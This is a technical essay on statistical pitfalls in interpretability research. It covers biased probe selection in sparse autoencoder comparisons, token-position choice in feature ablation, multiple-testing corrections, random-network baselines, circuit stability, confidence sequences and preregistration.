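If the researchers had picked the best probe in each set by its test score, adding autoencoders could never have looked harmful, because the best score in a set can't fall when the set grows.

Adding autoencoder probes to the five baselines would usually have looked helpful even if they were no better, because of the winner's curse. If all 11 probes were equally good and their errors independent, the best score among the 11 would beat the best baseline score by an average of 0.42 standard errors. An autoencoder probe would have the top score on 6/11 of the datasets, or 55%.

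Picking on validation data removes this bias, but adding weaker candidates can lower the average test AUC. Suppose that each autoencoder probe's true AUC is 0.01 below that of the best baseline, and that the difference between two validation scores has a standard error of 0.01. One added probe would be chosen over the baseline 16% of the time. With six added probes and independent errors, one of them would be chosen 45% of the time, and the average test AUC would fall by 0.0045. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding several probes at once may put autoencoders at a disadvantage. This might partly explain the slight fall in the first row of the table. Autoencoder probes also did worse on average in the direct comparisons, which don't have this problem.

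### Why counting wins misleads

Before the full paper, its two lead researchers, Subhash and Josh, published a preliminary report that counted how often an autoencoder probe beat the baselines on test data. The probe beat them in 27% of the comparisons with varying amounts of training data, in 35% when there were fewer than 34 examples, and on over 60% of datasets when many training labels were wrong. They concluded that autoencoder probes were a useful addition to the toolkit, but the full paper reached the opposite conclusion.

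A 27% win rate is useful only to a researcher who can tell in advance which cases will be wins. If autoencoders gained one point of AUC on 30 datasets and lost three points on 70, their win rate would be 30%, but switching to them on every dataset would lower AUC by 1.8 points on average. Using them only on the 30 datasets where they win would raise the average by just 0.3 points. Subhash and Josh made a similar point, since both the largest wins and the largest losses came with the smallest training sets.

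If half of the training labels are flipped, the labels contain no information about the task, and chance determines which probe wins. The margins can still be large, because a probe trained on random labels may happen to point in roughly the right direction or the wrong one. A high win rate when nearly half of the labels are flipped is therefore weak evidence that a method is robust.

The count also depends heavily on the baseline. In another experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues let the autoencoder probe use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, instead of its last-token activation. They then gave the baseline a similar advantage by using a probe that learns which tokens to weight most.

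| Autoencoder probe uses | Baseline uses | Autoencoder wins | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| last token | last token | 1 of 46 (2.2%) | 0.4% to 11.3% |
| whole text | last token | 9 of 46 (19.6%) | 10.7% to 33.2% |
| either, picked on validation data | either, picked on validation data | 4 of 46 (8.7%) | 3.4% to 20.3% |

(The paper describes a random sample of 60 datasets, but its table of results has 46 rows, and the three percentages match whole numbers out of 46.)

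The rise from 1 to 9 wins would be significant in a McNemar test regardless of how the wins overlapped, with a p-value between 0.008 and 0.02. The fall from 9 to 4 would not be significant, because the p-value would be at least 0.06. The evidence that a stronger baseline removes much of the advantage on new datasets is weaker than it looks from the percentages. But the comparison in the middle row was unfair, because only one of the probes could use the whole text.

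Counting wins also gives every dataset equal weight. On 19 of the 46 datasets, the ordinary baseline already had an AUC of at least 0.995, so an autoencoder had almost no room to improve on it.

### Datasets as the unit of inference

The 113 test sets contain about 220,000 examples. Resampling those examples would show how much the average gain might change with new examples of the same 113 tasks. A claim that autoencoders don't help with probing also covers other tasks, so the unit of analysis is the dataset, and each dataset contributes one paired difference.

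Error bars in other autoencoder papers measure other kinds of uncertainty. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) averages a difference over four classification tasks and resamples the test examples, so its intervals apply only to those four tasks. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) averages over 113 probing tasks and reports the standard deviation over five training runs of the autoencoder, which estimates how much results would vary across new training runs on the same tasks.

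Even datasets may not be independent. The 113 datasets came from 27 sources, two of which supplied 53. Twenty-one tasks involve detecting a particular phrase in a text, such as "credit card" or "blood pressure". In the preliminary report, autoencoders' advantage under label noise was clearest on these tasks, so the 21 apparent successes may be closer to one independent success.

The design effect shows roughly how much information is lost because datasets share sources. The average dataset shares its source with 13.7 others. If the gains on two datasets from the same source had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 13.7 × 0.1 = 2.4, and the 113 datasets would carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Resampling whole sources would account for this correlation, but the two large sources would make the interval unstable.

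A claim about autoencoders in general also needs more than a few trained autoencoders. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four similar variants with three random seeds each and scored them with a benchmark based on the same 113 datasets. With 16 features per probe, a different variant scored highest with each seed. Chanin still found this benchmark the most reliable of those he audited.

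### Choices that favoured one side

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the main comparison at layer 20 because the baselines did best there. A reader of their follow-up post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, objected that some concepts might have a clean autoencoder feature only at another layer. Baselines can make up for a poor layer by combining many weak signals, but a probe with 16 features can't. The reader suggested including every method at several layers in the sets, which seems right. Another commenter agreed that the choice somewhat favours the baselines but doubted that it made much difference.

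The researchers also chose which autoencoders to use, and how many features per probe, partly by average test AUC, which they disclose as a slight leak of test data. This can't explain why the autoencoders lost, since it should have helped them. By the same reasoning, the choice of layer is a more serious concern.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and found similar problems elsewhere. In one steering benchmark, simple directions scored 84.5 and autoencoder directions 42.3, but the two methods had different layers to choose from, and the selected settings were at different layers. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the gap shows an advantage for one complete pipeline and can't be attributed to the autoencoder itself. The same caution applies to the probing study, though its breadth makes the negative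 result fairly convincing for a researcher who would use these methods in the same way.

### Where to remove a feature

In tests that remove a feature, the researcher also has to choose a position. A feature can be active at hundreds of tokens, and researchers usually measure its effect at the token where it is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this token depends on the autoencoder. Two autoencoders may have nearly the same feature, but it may be most active in different sentences, so a difference in its measured effects may come from the sentences.

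Noël checked how often this happens with six autoencoders that Google released for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Noël matched features by the similarity of their directions and found that the two autoencoders in each pair picked the same token for only 30% to 48% of the matched features. In two of the pairs, the figures for nearly identical features were 60% and 52%.

To measure the consequences, Noël took two models and trained six autoencoders for each, all from the same random starting point, so feature 500, for example, began as the same direction in all six. Each had one difference in training, such as a lower learning rate or a different data order. Noël then removed each feature at up to six tokens and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed.

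The table compares three rules for choosing the tokens. Each percentage is the share of the variance in measured effects that comes from differences between autoencoders that vary from feature to feature. It excludes differences that affect every autoencoder or every feature equally.

| Rule | Tokens used | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own positions | where that autoencoder's feature is most active | 7.6% | 11.9% |
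| Shared, by minimum | ranked by the lowest of the six activations | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Shared, from all lists | on any autoencoder's own list and active in all six, ranked by average activation | 0.0% | 6.3% |

On the larger model, using the same tokens removed all the measurable disagreement. (The zeros mean the disagreement was too small to detect, since the method sets negative estimates to zero.) On the smaller model, the result depends on how the shared tokens are chosen. The minimum rule favours tokens on which the autoencoders already agree, so Noël added the other shared rule to test whether this made the disagreement look smaller. It partly did, although the other rule also left fewer features to compare (36 instead of 53).

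These figures exclude features with too few shared tokens. The minimum rule kept 55% of the features for the larger model and 35% for the smaller one. Before this restriction, disagreement accounted for 18.4% and 24.8% of the variance. Noël argues that the restriction makes the estimated effect of position conservative, because the omitted features vary most in where they are active. That is plausible, but no one can measure how much a shared position would reduce disagreement for features that have none, so the conclusion that most of the disagreement comes from position applies only to the features that remained.

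More text doesn't solve the problem. When Noël increased the evaluation text from 96 to 1,536 sequences, the share of features with the same top token in two autoencoders fell from 18% to 10% on the larger model, because each feature had more possible top tokens.

Measuring several positions per feature does help. Noël uses a reliability coefficient, which estimates how well the ranking of features would hold up with another autoencoder:

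**reliability = F / (F + D + P/n).**

Here F is the variance between features, D is the variance from disagreement between autoencoders, P is the variance between positions for the same feature, and n is the number of positions. In Noël's first version of the experiment, which used each autoencoder's own positions, F, D and P were 16.9%, 12.5% and 67.4% of the variance. The reliability is 0.42 with six positions per feature and would be 0.17 with the usual single position. If positions are correlated, additional ones help less than the formula implies.

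### A different question or a biased answer

A feature's top token is the right place to measure how much the feature matters where it is most active. But when testing whether two autoencoders give a feature the same role, using a separate top token for each autoencoder biases the answer, because it mixes differences between sentences with differences between autoencoders.

So a researcher has to write down the claim before she can tell whether a choice changes the question or biases the answer. Even with unlimited data, a feature's effect at its top token would differ from its average effect over all the tokens where it is active, and both numbers would be correct. But if she picks a probe by its test score, that score overstates a fixed quantity, the probe's AUC on new examples. Unlimited data would remove this bias, but not others, such as the bias from comparing a method with an untuned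 baseline.

| Choice | Question it can answer | Claim it would bias |
|---|---|---|
| Measure each feature at its own top token | How much does it matter at its peak? | Two autoencoders disagree about the feature |
| Give only the autoencoder probe the whole text | Does this probe beat a last-token probe? | Autoencoder features are better than raw activations |
| Pick the winner on test data | Which probe did best on these examples? | The winner's score will hold on new examples |

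The choice of question can even reverse a result. Noël compared features that are rarely active with features from a random dictionary. The rare features' effects were 0.68 times as large as the random ones' (interval 0.46 to 0.96). But how much removing a feature changes the activation depends on how active the feature is. When the effects were divided by the size of that change, the rare features' effects were 1.69 times as large (1.17 to 2.50). The intervals exclude 1 in opposite directions, but both results can be right, because removing a rare feature has a smaller total effect and a larger effect per unit of change.

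But computing both ratios and publishing only the preferred one is the same as reporting only the best layer.

### What five papers report

Noël checked five papers that remove single features and report the size of the effect. In the sections Noël reviewed, four don't state the token position used. The fifth, by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic in 2024, used one hand-picked token. (Noël's conclusion says that none of the five reports the position, which contradicts Noël's table.) None of the five clearly states whether it divided effects by the size of the change, although this question applies differently to the measure used in one of them.

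The audit covers only what the papers report, and Noël expects that some researchers used controls without describing them. The five papers were selected, so the audit can't show how common the omission is. In a first draft, Noël used the top-token rule without mentioning it and concluded that a feature's importance isn't really a property of the feature. Noël withdrew that conclusion after repeating the measurements at shared positions.

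The omission is most worrying when a paper compares autoencoders. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one of the five, tests features that respond to a single word. It reports that the effect of removing such a feature differs between families of autoencoders, even on the same model. If the paper scored each family at its own top tokens, some of this difference could come from the tokens. The audit gives no reason to think the finding is wrong, but a reader needs the position rule to judge it.

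### What a methods section should state

For a comparison of methods, a reader needs at least:

- every method the researchers tried, including those they dropped, and what each could use, such as the last token or the whole text;
- how many settings they tried for each method, on which data, and any choice they carried over from earlier runs, such as the layer;
- which data decided the winner, and how they broke ties.

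For a test that changes or removes features, a reader also needs:

- the rule for choosing positions, including whose activations it uses and whether every autoencoder in the comparison shares the same positions;
- how many positions they measured per feature and how they combined them;
- which tokens and features they left out, and whether they divided the effect by the size of the change.

Leaving out tokens can change the results substantially. The first token in a sequence often has an unusually large activation, and in Noël's data, including it changed one autoencoder's explained variance from 0.86 to −3.5.

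A paper can report most of this in a few sentences: "We tried five baselines and six autoencoder probes, with ten settings each, at the layer where the baselines did best. We picked winners on validation data and broke ties in favour of the autoencoder." It can state the rule for choosing positions just as briefly: "For each feature, we ranked tokens by its lowest activation across the autoencoders and removed it at the top six. We dropped features with fewer than six such tokens."

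## Searching thousands of components: circuits, concepts and false discoveries

A paper can list every probe it compared, but some searches test every component of a model, which may have tens of thousands. In the triage study, Basu and colleagues gave Steerling the 200 physician-written cases in versions that described the patient as white, Black or Hispanic, and tested whether the activation of each of the model's 33,732 medical concepts differed by race.

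If race made no difference to any concept, testing each one at the 5% level would still flag about 5% of them, or 1,690. To limit such false positives, the researchers controlled the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among significant results, at 5%. "Hundreds" of concepts still differed significantly between the groups, although the model's accuracy didn't (p = 0.24). The paper doesn't give the exact number, name the concepts or report how large the differences were.

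If 300 concepts passed, we would expect no more than about 15 to be false positives, so the change of wording probably affected many activations. But whether a reader can trust any particular concept on the list depends on the correction.

### Three corrections on one list

Suppose a researcher removes eight attention heads one at a time and gets a p-value for each. Five are below 0.05. The table shows the limits that three procedures set for each p-value.

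| Head | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| B | 0.007 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.01250 |
| C | 0.019 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 |
| D | 0.024 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.02500 |
| E | 0.041 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | 0.03125 |
| F | 0.22 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.03750 |
| G | 0.48 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | 0.04375 |
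| H | 0.74 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 |
| **Heads kept** | | **A** | **A, B** | **A, B, C, D** |

The *Bonferroni* correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With eight tests, a head with no effect has at most a 0.625% chance of passing. Even if none of the eight heads has an effect, these chances add up to at most 5%, so the correction limits the *familywise error rate*, the chance of at least one false positive, to 5%. This limit holds whether or not the tests are related.

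*Holm* compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni. To see why, suppose that six of the eight heads have no effect. At most two real effects can come before the first of these six in the list, so its limit is at most 0.05/6. The chance that any of the six has a p-value that small is at most 6 × 0.05/6, or 5%. Holm keeps every head that Bonferroni keeps and sometimes more, so for p-values there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni. Bonferroni does give simple intervals, though. Replacing 1.96 with 2.73 gives eight intervals that have at least a 95% chance of all containing their true values.

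*Benjamini–Hochberg* compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/8 and keeps every head up to the last one that passes. Head D passes, so the procedure also keeps C, whose p-value is slightly above its own limit. D's limit of 0.025 would let through at most 8 × 0.025 = 0.2 false positives on average, which is 5% of the four heads kept. The procedure controls the false discovery rate because it uses the loosest cut-off that keeps this estimated share within 5%.

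Holm's guarantee covers a claim about a named component, such as "head B affects the output", while Benjamini–Hochberg's covers a claim about the list as a whole, such as "most of these heads affect the output". The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a single entry that a reader picks out as the most interesting.

Suppose 300 concepts passed in the race search, of which 285 simply respond to words for race and 15 concern something troubling, such as how much pain a patient can bear. A false discovery rate of 5% allows for about 15 false positives, and these could be the 15 troubling concepts. The 285 obvious concepts also make it easier for the others to pass, because the p-value cut-off is 0.00044 with 300 discoveries but would be 0.000022 with only 15. A researcher who wants to name one concept should apply Holm to the whole search, or test that concept again on new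 cases.

### Components that rise and fall together

The standard proof for Benjamini–Hochberg assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way. Steerling computes all its concepts from the same activations, so their chance fluctuations are probably related. Most experiments then tend to have no false positives, while a few have hundreds. A version that is valid under any kind of dependence divides the limits by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m for m tests, which is about 11 for 33,732 concepts.

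Bonferroni and Holm stay valid when tests are related, but they can be much stricter than necessary. If 1,000 features are really 20 groups of near-copies, Bonferroni requires an effect to be 4.06 standard errors from zero, although 20 independent tests would require only 3.02. The researcher usually doesn't know how many groups there are.

*Permutation of the maximum* finds the right cut-off from the data. To compare the white and Black versions of each case, for example, it works like this:

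1. For each concept, compute the average difference between the two versions and divide it by its standard error.
2. Toss a coin for each case. If it lands heads, swap that case's two labels for every concept at once.
3. Recompute all 33,732 statistics and write down only the largest, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The cut-off is the value that 5% of these maxima exceed.

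If race made no difference, the labels would be arbitrary and the real maximum would be just one more draw from the same distribution. The chance that any concept exceeded the cut-off would then be 5%. Swapping a case's labels for all concepts together preserves the relations among them, so if many concepts are near-copies, the maxima are smaller and the cut-off falls. The method also treats the case as the unit of inference. (The study's accuracy test apparently didn't use the pairing of cases, which would probably have made it more sensitive.)

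Without the division in step 1, a few concepts with large, noisy activations would set the cut-off for all the others. The procedure needs no new model runs, so it takes little compute even for a large search.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity significantly predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI researchers face a similar problem.

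Their evidence is that many methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Heat maps of the important parts of an image can still look sensible after researchers randomise the network. Probes recover grammatical information from random networks, and sparse autoencoders find features in them that look interpretable. Exhaustive searches have also found circuits in small random networks. In a further demonstration, Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an older language model. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

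Two separate problems can produce such results, and correcting for the number of tests fixes only one of them.

The salmon result was due to chance. A dead brain contains no information about photographs, so a second scan would have highlighted different spots. Correcting for the number of tests would have removed nearly all such spots.

The random BERT is different, because its activations do depend on the words in the sentence. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, and words like "awful" predict a bad review. A probe can learn to undo some of the scrambling and would probably succeed on new sentences too. More data would make the p-value smaller. Bonferroni can't help here, because the null hypothesis that the activations carry no information about the review is simply false. It is also too easy to reject, since rejecting it shows nothing about what the model learned.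 (Some of the correlations in the demonstration may be chance findings as well, because the researchers marked every direction with a p-value below 0.05.)

The remedy they propose is to run the same method on B randomised copies of the network and see how often a copy does as well as the trained model:

**p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).**

They tried this with 20 random copies on three probing tasks. On film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. On parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. For the locations of places, they randomised a Pythia model's layers but kept its trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone predicted location better than guessing, and the last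 trained layers did clearly better than the randomised ones.

With only 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. A layer is significant at the 0.05 level only if it beats every copy, and even then it would not be significant after a Bonferroni or Holm correction for BERT's 12 layers. Passing Bonferroni would take at least 239 copies. The result for film reviews is weak evidence that training added nothing, especially because the trained model's lead grew in the later layers.

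The choice of comparison also determines what a significant result means:

| Comparison | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| The same activations with shuffled labels | The activations carry information about the label |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | The trained layers add something to the embeddings |
| A fully random network | Training added something somewhere |

The race search has the same weakness as the shuffled labels. The versions of each case contain different words, so some concepts will almost certainly differ, and a test with enough cases will detect those differences. A more informative test would check whether changing the patient's race has a larger effect than other changes of wording, such as describing the patient as left-handed.

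In the triage study, 3,695 of the 16,384 autoencoder features were associated with hazards after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which allows for only about 185 false positives. Yet holding the top 20 at high levels changed none of the model's verdicts. Like the study's probe, a feature could pass the test just by distinguishing text written by physicians from text written by patients.

Méloux and colleagues themselves call beating a random network "a very low bar". They think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same measurements, in which case more data of the same kind wouldn't help choose between them. Circuits are a good place to look for this problem, because a search returns one small set of components out of a vast number of possible sets.

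### Early tests of circuits

In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues set out three formal tests for circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They reasoned that an ideal circuit should perform a task as well as the whole model, that the rest of the model should be useless for the task without it, and that it should have no unnecessary connections. Two circuits that researchers had built by hand passed all three tests. Of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed a single test, and the other two, both in GPT-2 small, failed all three. Of these two, one handles sentences like the example with Ann and Tom ("indirect object identification"), and the other completes a phrase such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year ("greater-than").

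To judge whether a connection was unnecessary, the researchers compared it with irrelevant ones. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections and measured the change, repeating this up to 10,000 times. To count as necessary, a connection in the original circuit had to cause a larger change when removed than 90% of these irrelevant ones did. The researchers applied a Bonferroni correction across the connections they tested. About half the connections in the greater-than circuit could be removed with no loss, as could about a fifth of those in the other circuit.

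In these tests the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes when the test fails to find a fault. A Bonferroni correction, which normally makes it harder to claim a discovery, therefore makes it easier for a circuit to pass. A small sample does too. One circuit passed the test for unnecessary connections, although the researchers could still remove a few connections without any effect. They also note that they didn't measure how often two of their tests miss a real fault.

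The circuits did much better when compared with random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model. This is good evidence that the discovered circuits aren't arbitrary, but because the comparison starts with circuits already found, it doesn't show whether another search would have found the same ones.

### Would the same search find the same circuit?

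Méloux and colleagues tested this in their 2026 variance analysis, using three small language models and three tasks, including the two GPT-2 tasks above. The discovery methods give each connection an importance score for every input, average the scores over a dataset, and keep the connections with the highest averages. The researchers resampled the inputs 100 times and repeated the whole search each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

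| What changed | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Inputs resampled with replacement | 0.561 |
| New datasets | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

If two circuits have 100 connections each, an overlap of 0.561 means they share 72, and an overlap of 0.8 means they share 89.

New datasets changed the circuits less than resampling the old ones did, which is odd. The researchers suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording, while particular connections appear and disappear with sampling noise. But new datasets have sampling noise too. A resample leaves out about 37% of the inputs and repeats others, so it may contain less variety than a new dataset. The averages also cover different tasks, because the researchers paraphrased prompts for only two of the three.

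Part of the instability comes from the scores. In GPT-2 small, the researchers had enough compute to measure each connection's effect exactly. The standard deviation of this effect across inputs was often close to half its mean, and with a fast approximation it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over 100 inputs would reduce the standard error to about 5% of the mean for the exact method and about 10% for the approximation. But the search then applies a cut-off, so a small change in an average score can move a connection in or out of the circuit. When many connections are near the cut-off, two searches can disagree a lot even if their scores are similar.

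Changing the method made a bigger difference than changing the data. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one circuit for the Ann-and-Tom task had an overlap of only 0.071 with the reference circuit. The circuits had nine and six connections, and shared one of the 14 distinct connections between them. But both disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, and two poor explanations are likely to differ anyway. The greater-than task gives stronger evidence. Two circuits with 10 and 28 connections shared only three, an overlap of 0.086, yet each disagreed with the full model on only about 20% of inputs. A researcher who ran only one of these searches would have no reason to suspect that such a different circuit could do about as well.

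The study tentatively suggests a mean overlap above 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. The average of 0.561 is well below that. However, the overlap counts every connection equally, so some connections in a circuit could be stable even when others change. Reporting how often each connection appears across the resamples would show this, and it requires no further resampling. *Certified Circuits* extends the idea by rerunning any discovery method on random subsets of the data and giving guarantees about which components belong in the circuit.

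A stable circuit can still be wrong. A method that always picked the first ten connections in the model would have a perfect overlap of 1.

### Intervals for components already selected

Most studies run a search once and then compute intervals for the components it found. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, published in October 2026, explains the limits of such intervals. The researchers gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 letters, each a B or a C. Changing the number of Bs shifted the model's preference between two answer words. To find the attention heads responsible, they ranked all 384 heads and kept 192, tested those one at a time and kept 48, then built up a set of at most 12. Removing the selected heads reduced the effect of the letter count by 65.5% to 91.6%, depending on the order of the letters.

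The study warns that its bootstrap intervals hold fixed both the selected heads and the runs that supplied replacement activations. For randomly ordered letters, its selection method scored 0.039 higher than a simpler one, with an interval of 0.015 to 0.065. That interval describes how the difference between these two sets of eight heads would vary with new prompts, but not how it would vary if someone reran both searches and got different heads. In an earlier version of the experiment, three searches on randomly ordered letters gave sets that overlapped by as little as 5/9.

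Such an interval is fine for a claim about named heads, as long as the test prompts were not used to choose them. The other three orderings have only one prompt for each number of Bs, so the researchers had to select and test on the same inputs, and they rightly report no interval for new prompts. A claim that the method finds important heads needs a wider interval, computed by repeating the whole search in every resample, as the variance analysis did.

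The researchers did repeat the search in a significance test. For randomly ordered letters, they shuffled the "many Bs" and "few Bs" labels within pairs of prompts and ran the full selection again, 99 times. As with permutation of the maximum, each shuffled search had the same opportunity as the real one to find heads that score well by chance. None scored as well as the real search, so the p-value is 1/100, the lowest possible with 99 shuffles. The interval for the chance that a shuffled search does as well runs from 0% to 3.7%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the heads' score, but other sets of heads might do equally well.

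### Watching the results as they arrive

A researcher who tests a circuit often looks at the running average and stops when the result seems clear. But an ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the sample size was chosen beforehand. If she tests for an effect at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, her chance of a false positive is about 19% instead of 5%.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) handles this with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size at once. The researcher can then check the results at any time and stop for any reason.

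A simple way to build one is to divide the 5% error among all possible sample sizes. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality implies that the average of n independent trials lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true mean, except with probability at most δ. Asiaee allows an error of

**δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)**

at sample size n. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so all the δₙ together add up to exactly 0.05. With 2,000 trials, the margin for a single planned look would be 3.0 points. The confidence sequence has a margin of 7.0 points, which is the price of being able to look at any time.

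Hoeffding's margins are wide because they allow for the most variable scores possible. A *betting* confidence sequence gives narrower margins when scores vary less. For each candidate value m of the true mean, a hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is correct, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The confidence sequence therefore excludes every m for which the gambler's money has reached 20 dollars.

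Asiaee tried both Hoeffding and betting intervals on circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the Ann-and-Tom task in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the model's normal behaviour restored by replacing the circuit's activations from a corrupted prompt with those from a normal one. It averaged between 95.9% and 97.2%. After 2,000 runs, the margin was about 7 points with Hoeffding and 0.5 points with betting. For the 13-head circuit, betting needed 102 runs to establish a true average of at least 90%, while Hoeffding needed 1,875. In a separate simulation, a researcher checked the interval after every ten trials and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. Both methods' intervals still contained the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level.

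A confidence sequence covers one quantity chosen in advance, so a researcher who scans many components still needs a correction. With Hoeffding's bound, this correction widens the margin only slightly. At 2,000 runs, applying Bonferroni to all 144 heads in GPT-2 small would widen the margin from 7.0 to 7.8 points, and correcting for 33,732 components would widen it to 8.6. The margin grows slowly because the number of components appears inside a logarithm under a square root. The number of runs is a greater obstacle, because each component needs its own 2,000.

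*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* combines this kind of monitoring with control of the false discovery rate. Khera removes one feature at a time and keeps a running measure of the evidence for each, much like the gambler's winnings. The *e-BH* procedure then selects k features out of m if each has a measure of at least m/(0.05k). With 16,384 features, a single discovery would need a measure of about 328,000, but 100 discoveries would need only about 3,300 each. This control of the false discovery rate holds however the features are related. The tests also measure whether removing a feature changes the model's behaviour, which the triage study's 3,695 associations could not show.

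Confidence sequences don't correct for clustered trials. Asiaee assumes that every trial draws a new input from the population, so running thousands of interventions on the same 30 prompts would still give intervals that are too narrow for new prompts.

The result also depends heavily on the intervention. In another experiment, Asiaee removed half the units in one layer of a small network that reads handwritten digits. He then replaced the values of the same units in the original and reduced networks with values from a different image, and checked whether the two networks still agreed. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced, and 68.9% of the time, with a margin of 4.6 points, when the chance was 50%. A paper that reports only one of these figures has to state how strong the intervention was.

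## Many experiments in one project: preregistration, matched controls and correction

A search over components is a single experiment with thousands of tests. A research project also contains many separate experiments, and most of them aren't mentioned in the abstract. Suppose a team runs 40 experiments and tests one hypothesis in each at the 5% level. If none of the effects is real, the expected number of false positives is 40 × 0.05 = 2. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

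A reader can use these numbers only if she knows about all 40 experiments. She can then work out that chance alone would produce five or more significant results only about 5% of the time, and if there were twelve, she could guess that around two were false. If the paper describes five significant results and leaves out the other 35 experiments, she can't distinguish this team from one that ran five experiments and succeeded every time.

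### What preregistration changes

*Preregistration* is a dated record of the hypotheses, analysis and decision rules, made before anyone sees the data. A preregistered test of an effect that doesn't exist still has a 5% chance of a false positive, and 40 such tests still produce two false positives on average.

Preregistration prevents hidden choices within each test. Suppose a researcher without a plan measures three outcomes and reports whichever gives the smallest p-value. If the outcomes are independent, her chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. Over 40 experiments she should expect 5.7 false positives instead of 2. A reader can't allow for this because the paper shows only one outcome per experiment.

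Preregistration also shows readers how many hypotheses were tested, provided that the team registers every experiment and reports every result. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes registering a prediction before generating the test data, and reports that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their preregistered thresholds. If each threshold had a 5% false-positive rate and all 15 hypotheses were false, at least two would pass by luck about 17% of the time. Two passes out of 15 would therefore be weak evidence by themselves, but a reader who saw only those two could not have known that. Bugaud followed up with interventions on the mechanism and a test on 300 new networks.

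### A status for every analysis

A table in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) lists more than 60 analyses from one project, with the status and outcome of each. About 40 are "preregistered", meaning Merin saved the thresholds and possible verdicts before the run. Merin thought of the analyses labelled "post hoc, rule before running" after seeing earlier results, but wrote down how to read each new result before seeing it. "Exploratory" analyses had a decision rule in the code but no preregistration, and "pilots" were trial runs for designing later experiments. The table also marks post hoc analyses that had no rule.

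The project asks whether language models compute intermediate results without writing them down. If a child has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13, a model might compute 60 on the way to 47. Even if a probe can read 60 from the activations, the model may not have computed it, because the activations also contain traces of the original numbers, which the probe could combine. Merin therefore used an *operation swap*, which compares pairs of problems that differ only in whether the first step adds or subtracts. If the model computes that step, the sum should be easier to read when the step adds, and the difference when it subtracts.

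These are some of the outcomes, most of which concern Ouro-1.4B, a small model that can run its activations through the same layers up to four times. Scores in points are differences in probe accuracy.

| Analysis | Status | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an intermediate value just before the answer | preregistered | unscorable, because the probe couldn't even read a digit from the question |
| Lead of the sum over other combinations | preregistered | unclear: 11.8 points, threshold 15 |
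| The same with new problems | preregistered, threshold set after the previous result | passed: 7.5 points, threshold 2.5 |
| Rank of the sum among all combinations | post hoc, rule before running | first in one study and second in the other, which weakened the claim |
| Operation swap | preregistered | passed: 15.7 points, threshold 5 |
| Operation swap where another model is about to write the value | preregistered | failed: 1.7 points, threshold 5 |
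| Why the swap failed there | exploratory | probes could read even random functions of the inputs almost perfectly |
| Revised swap on Ouro | preregistered, earlier results known | passed: ratio of 0.63, threshold 0.30 |
| Revised swap in small models trained for the purpose | preregistered | found the value in all five, but also in 1 of 270 simulated datasets without it |

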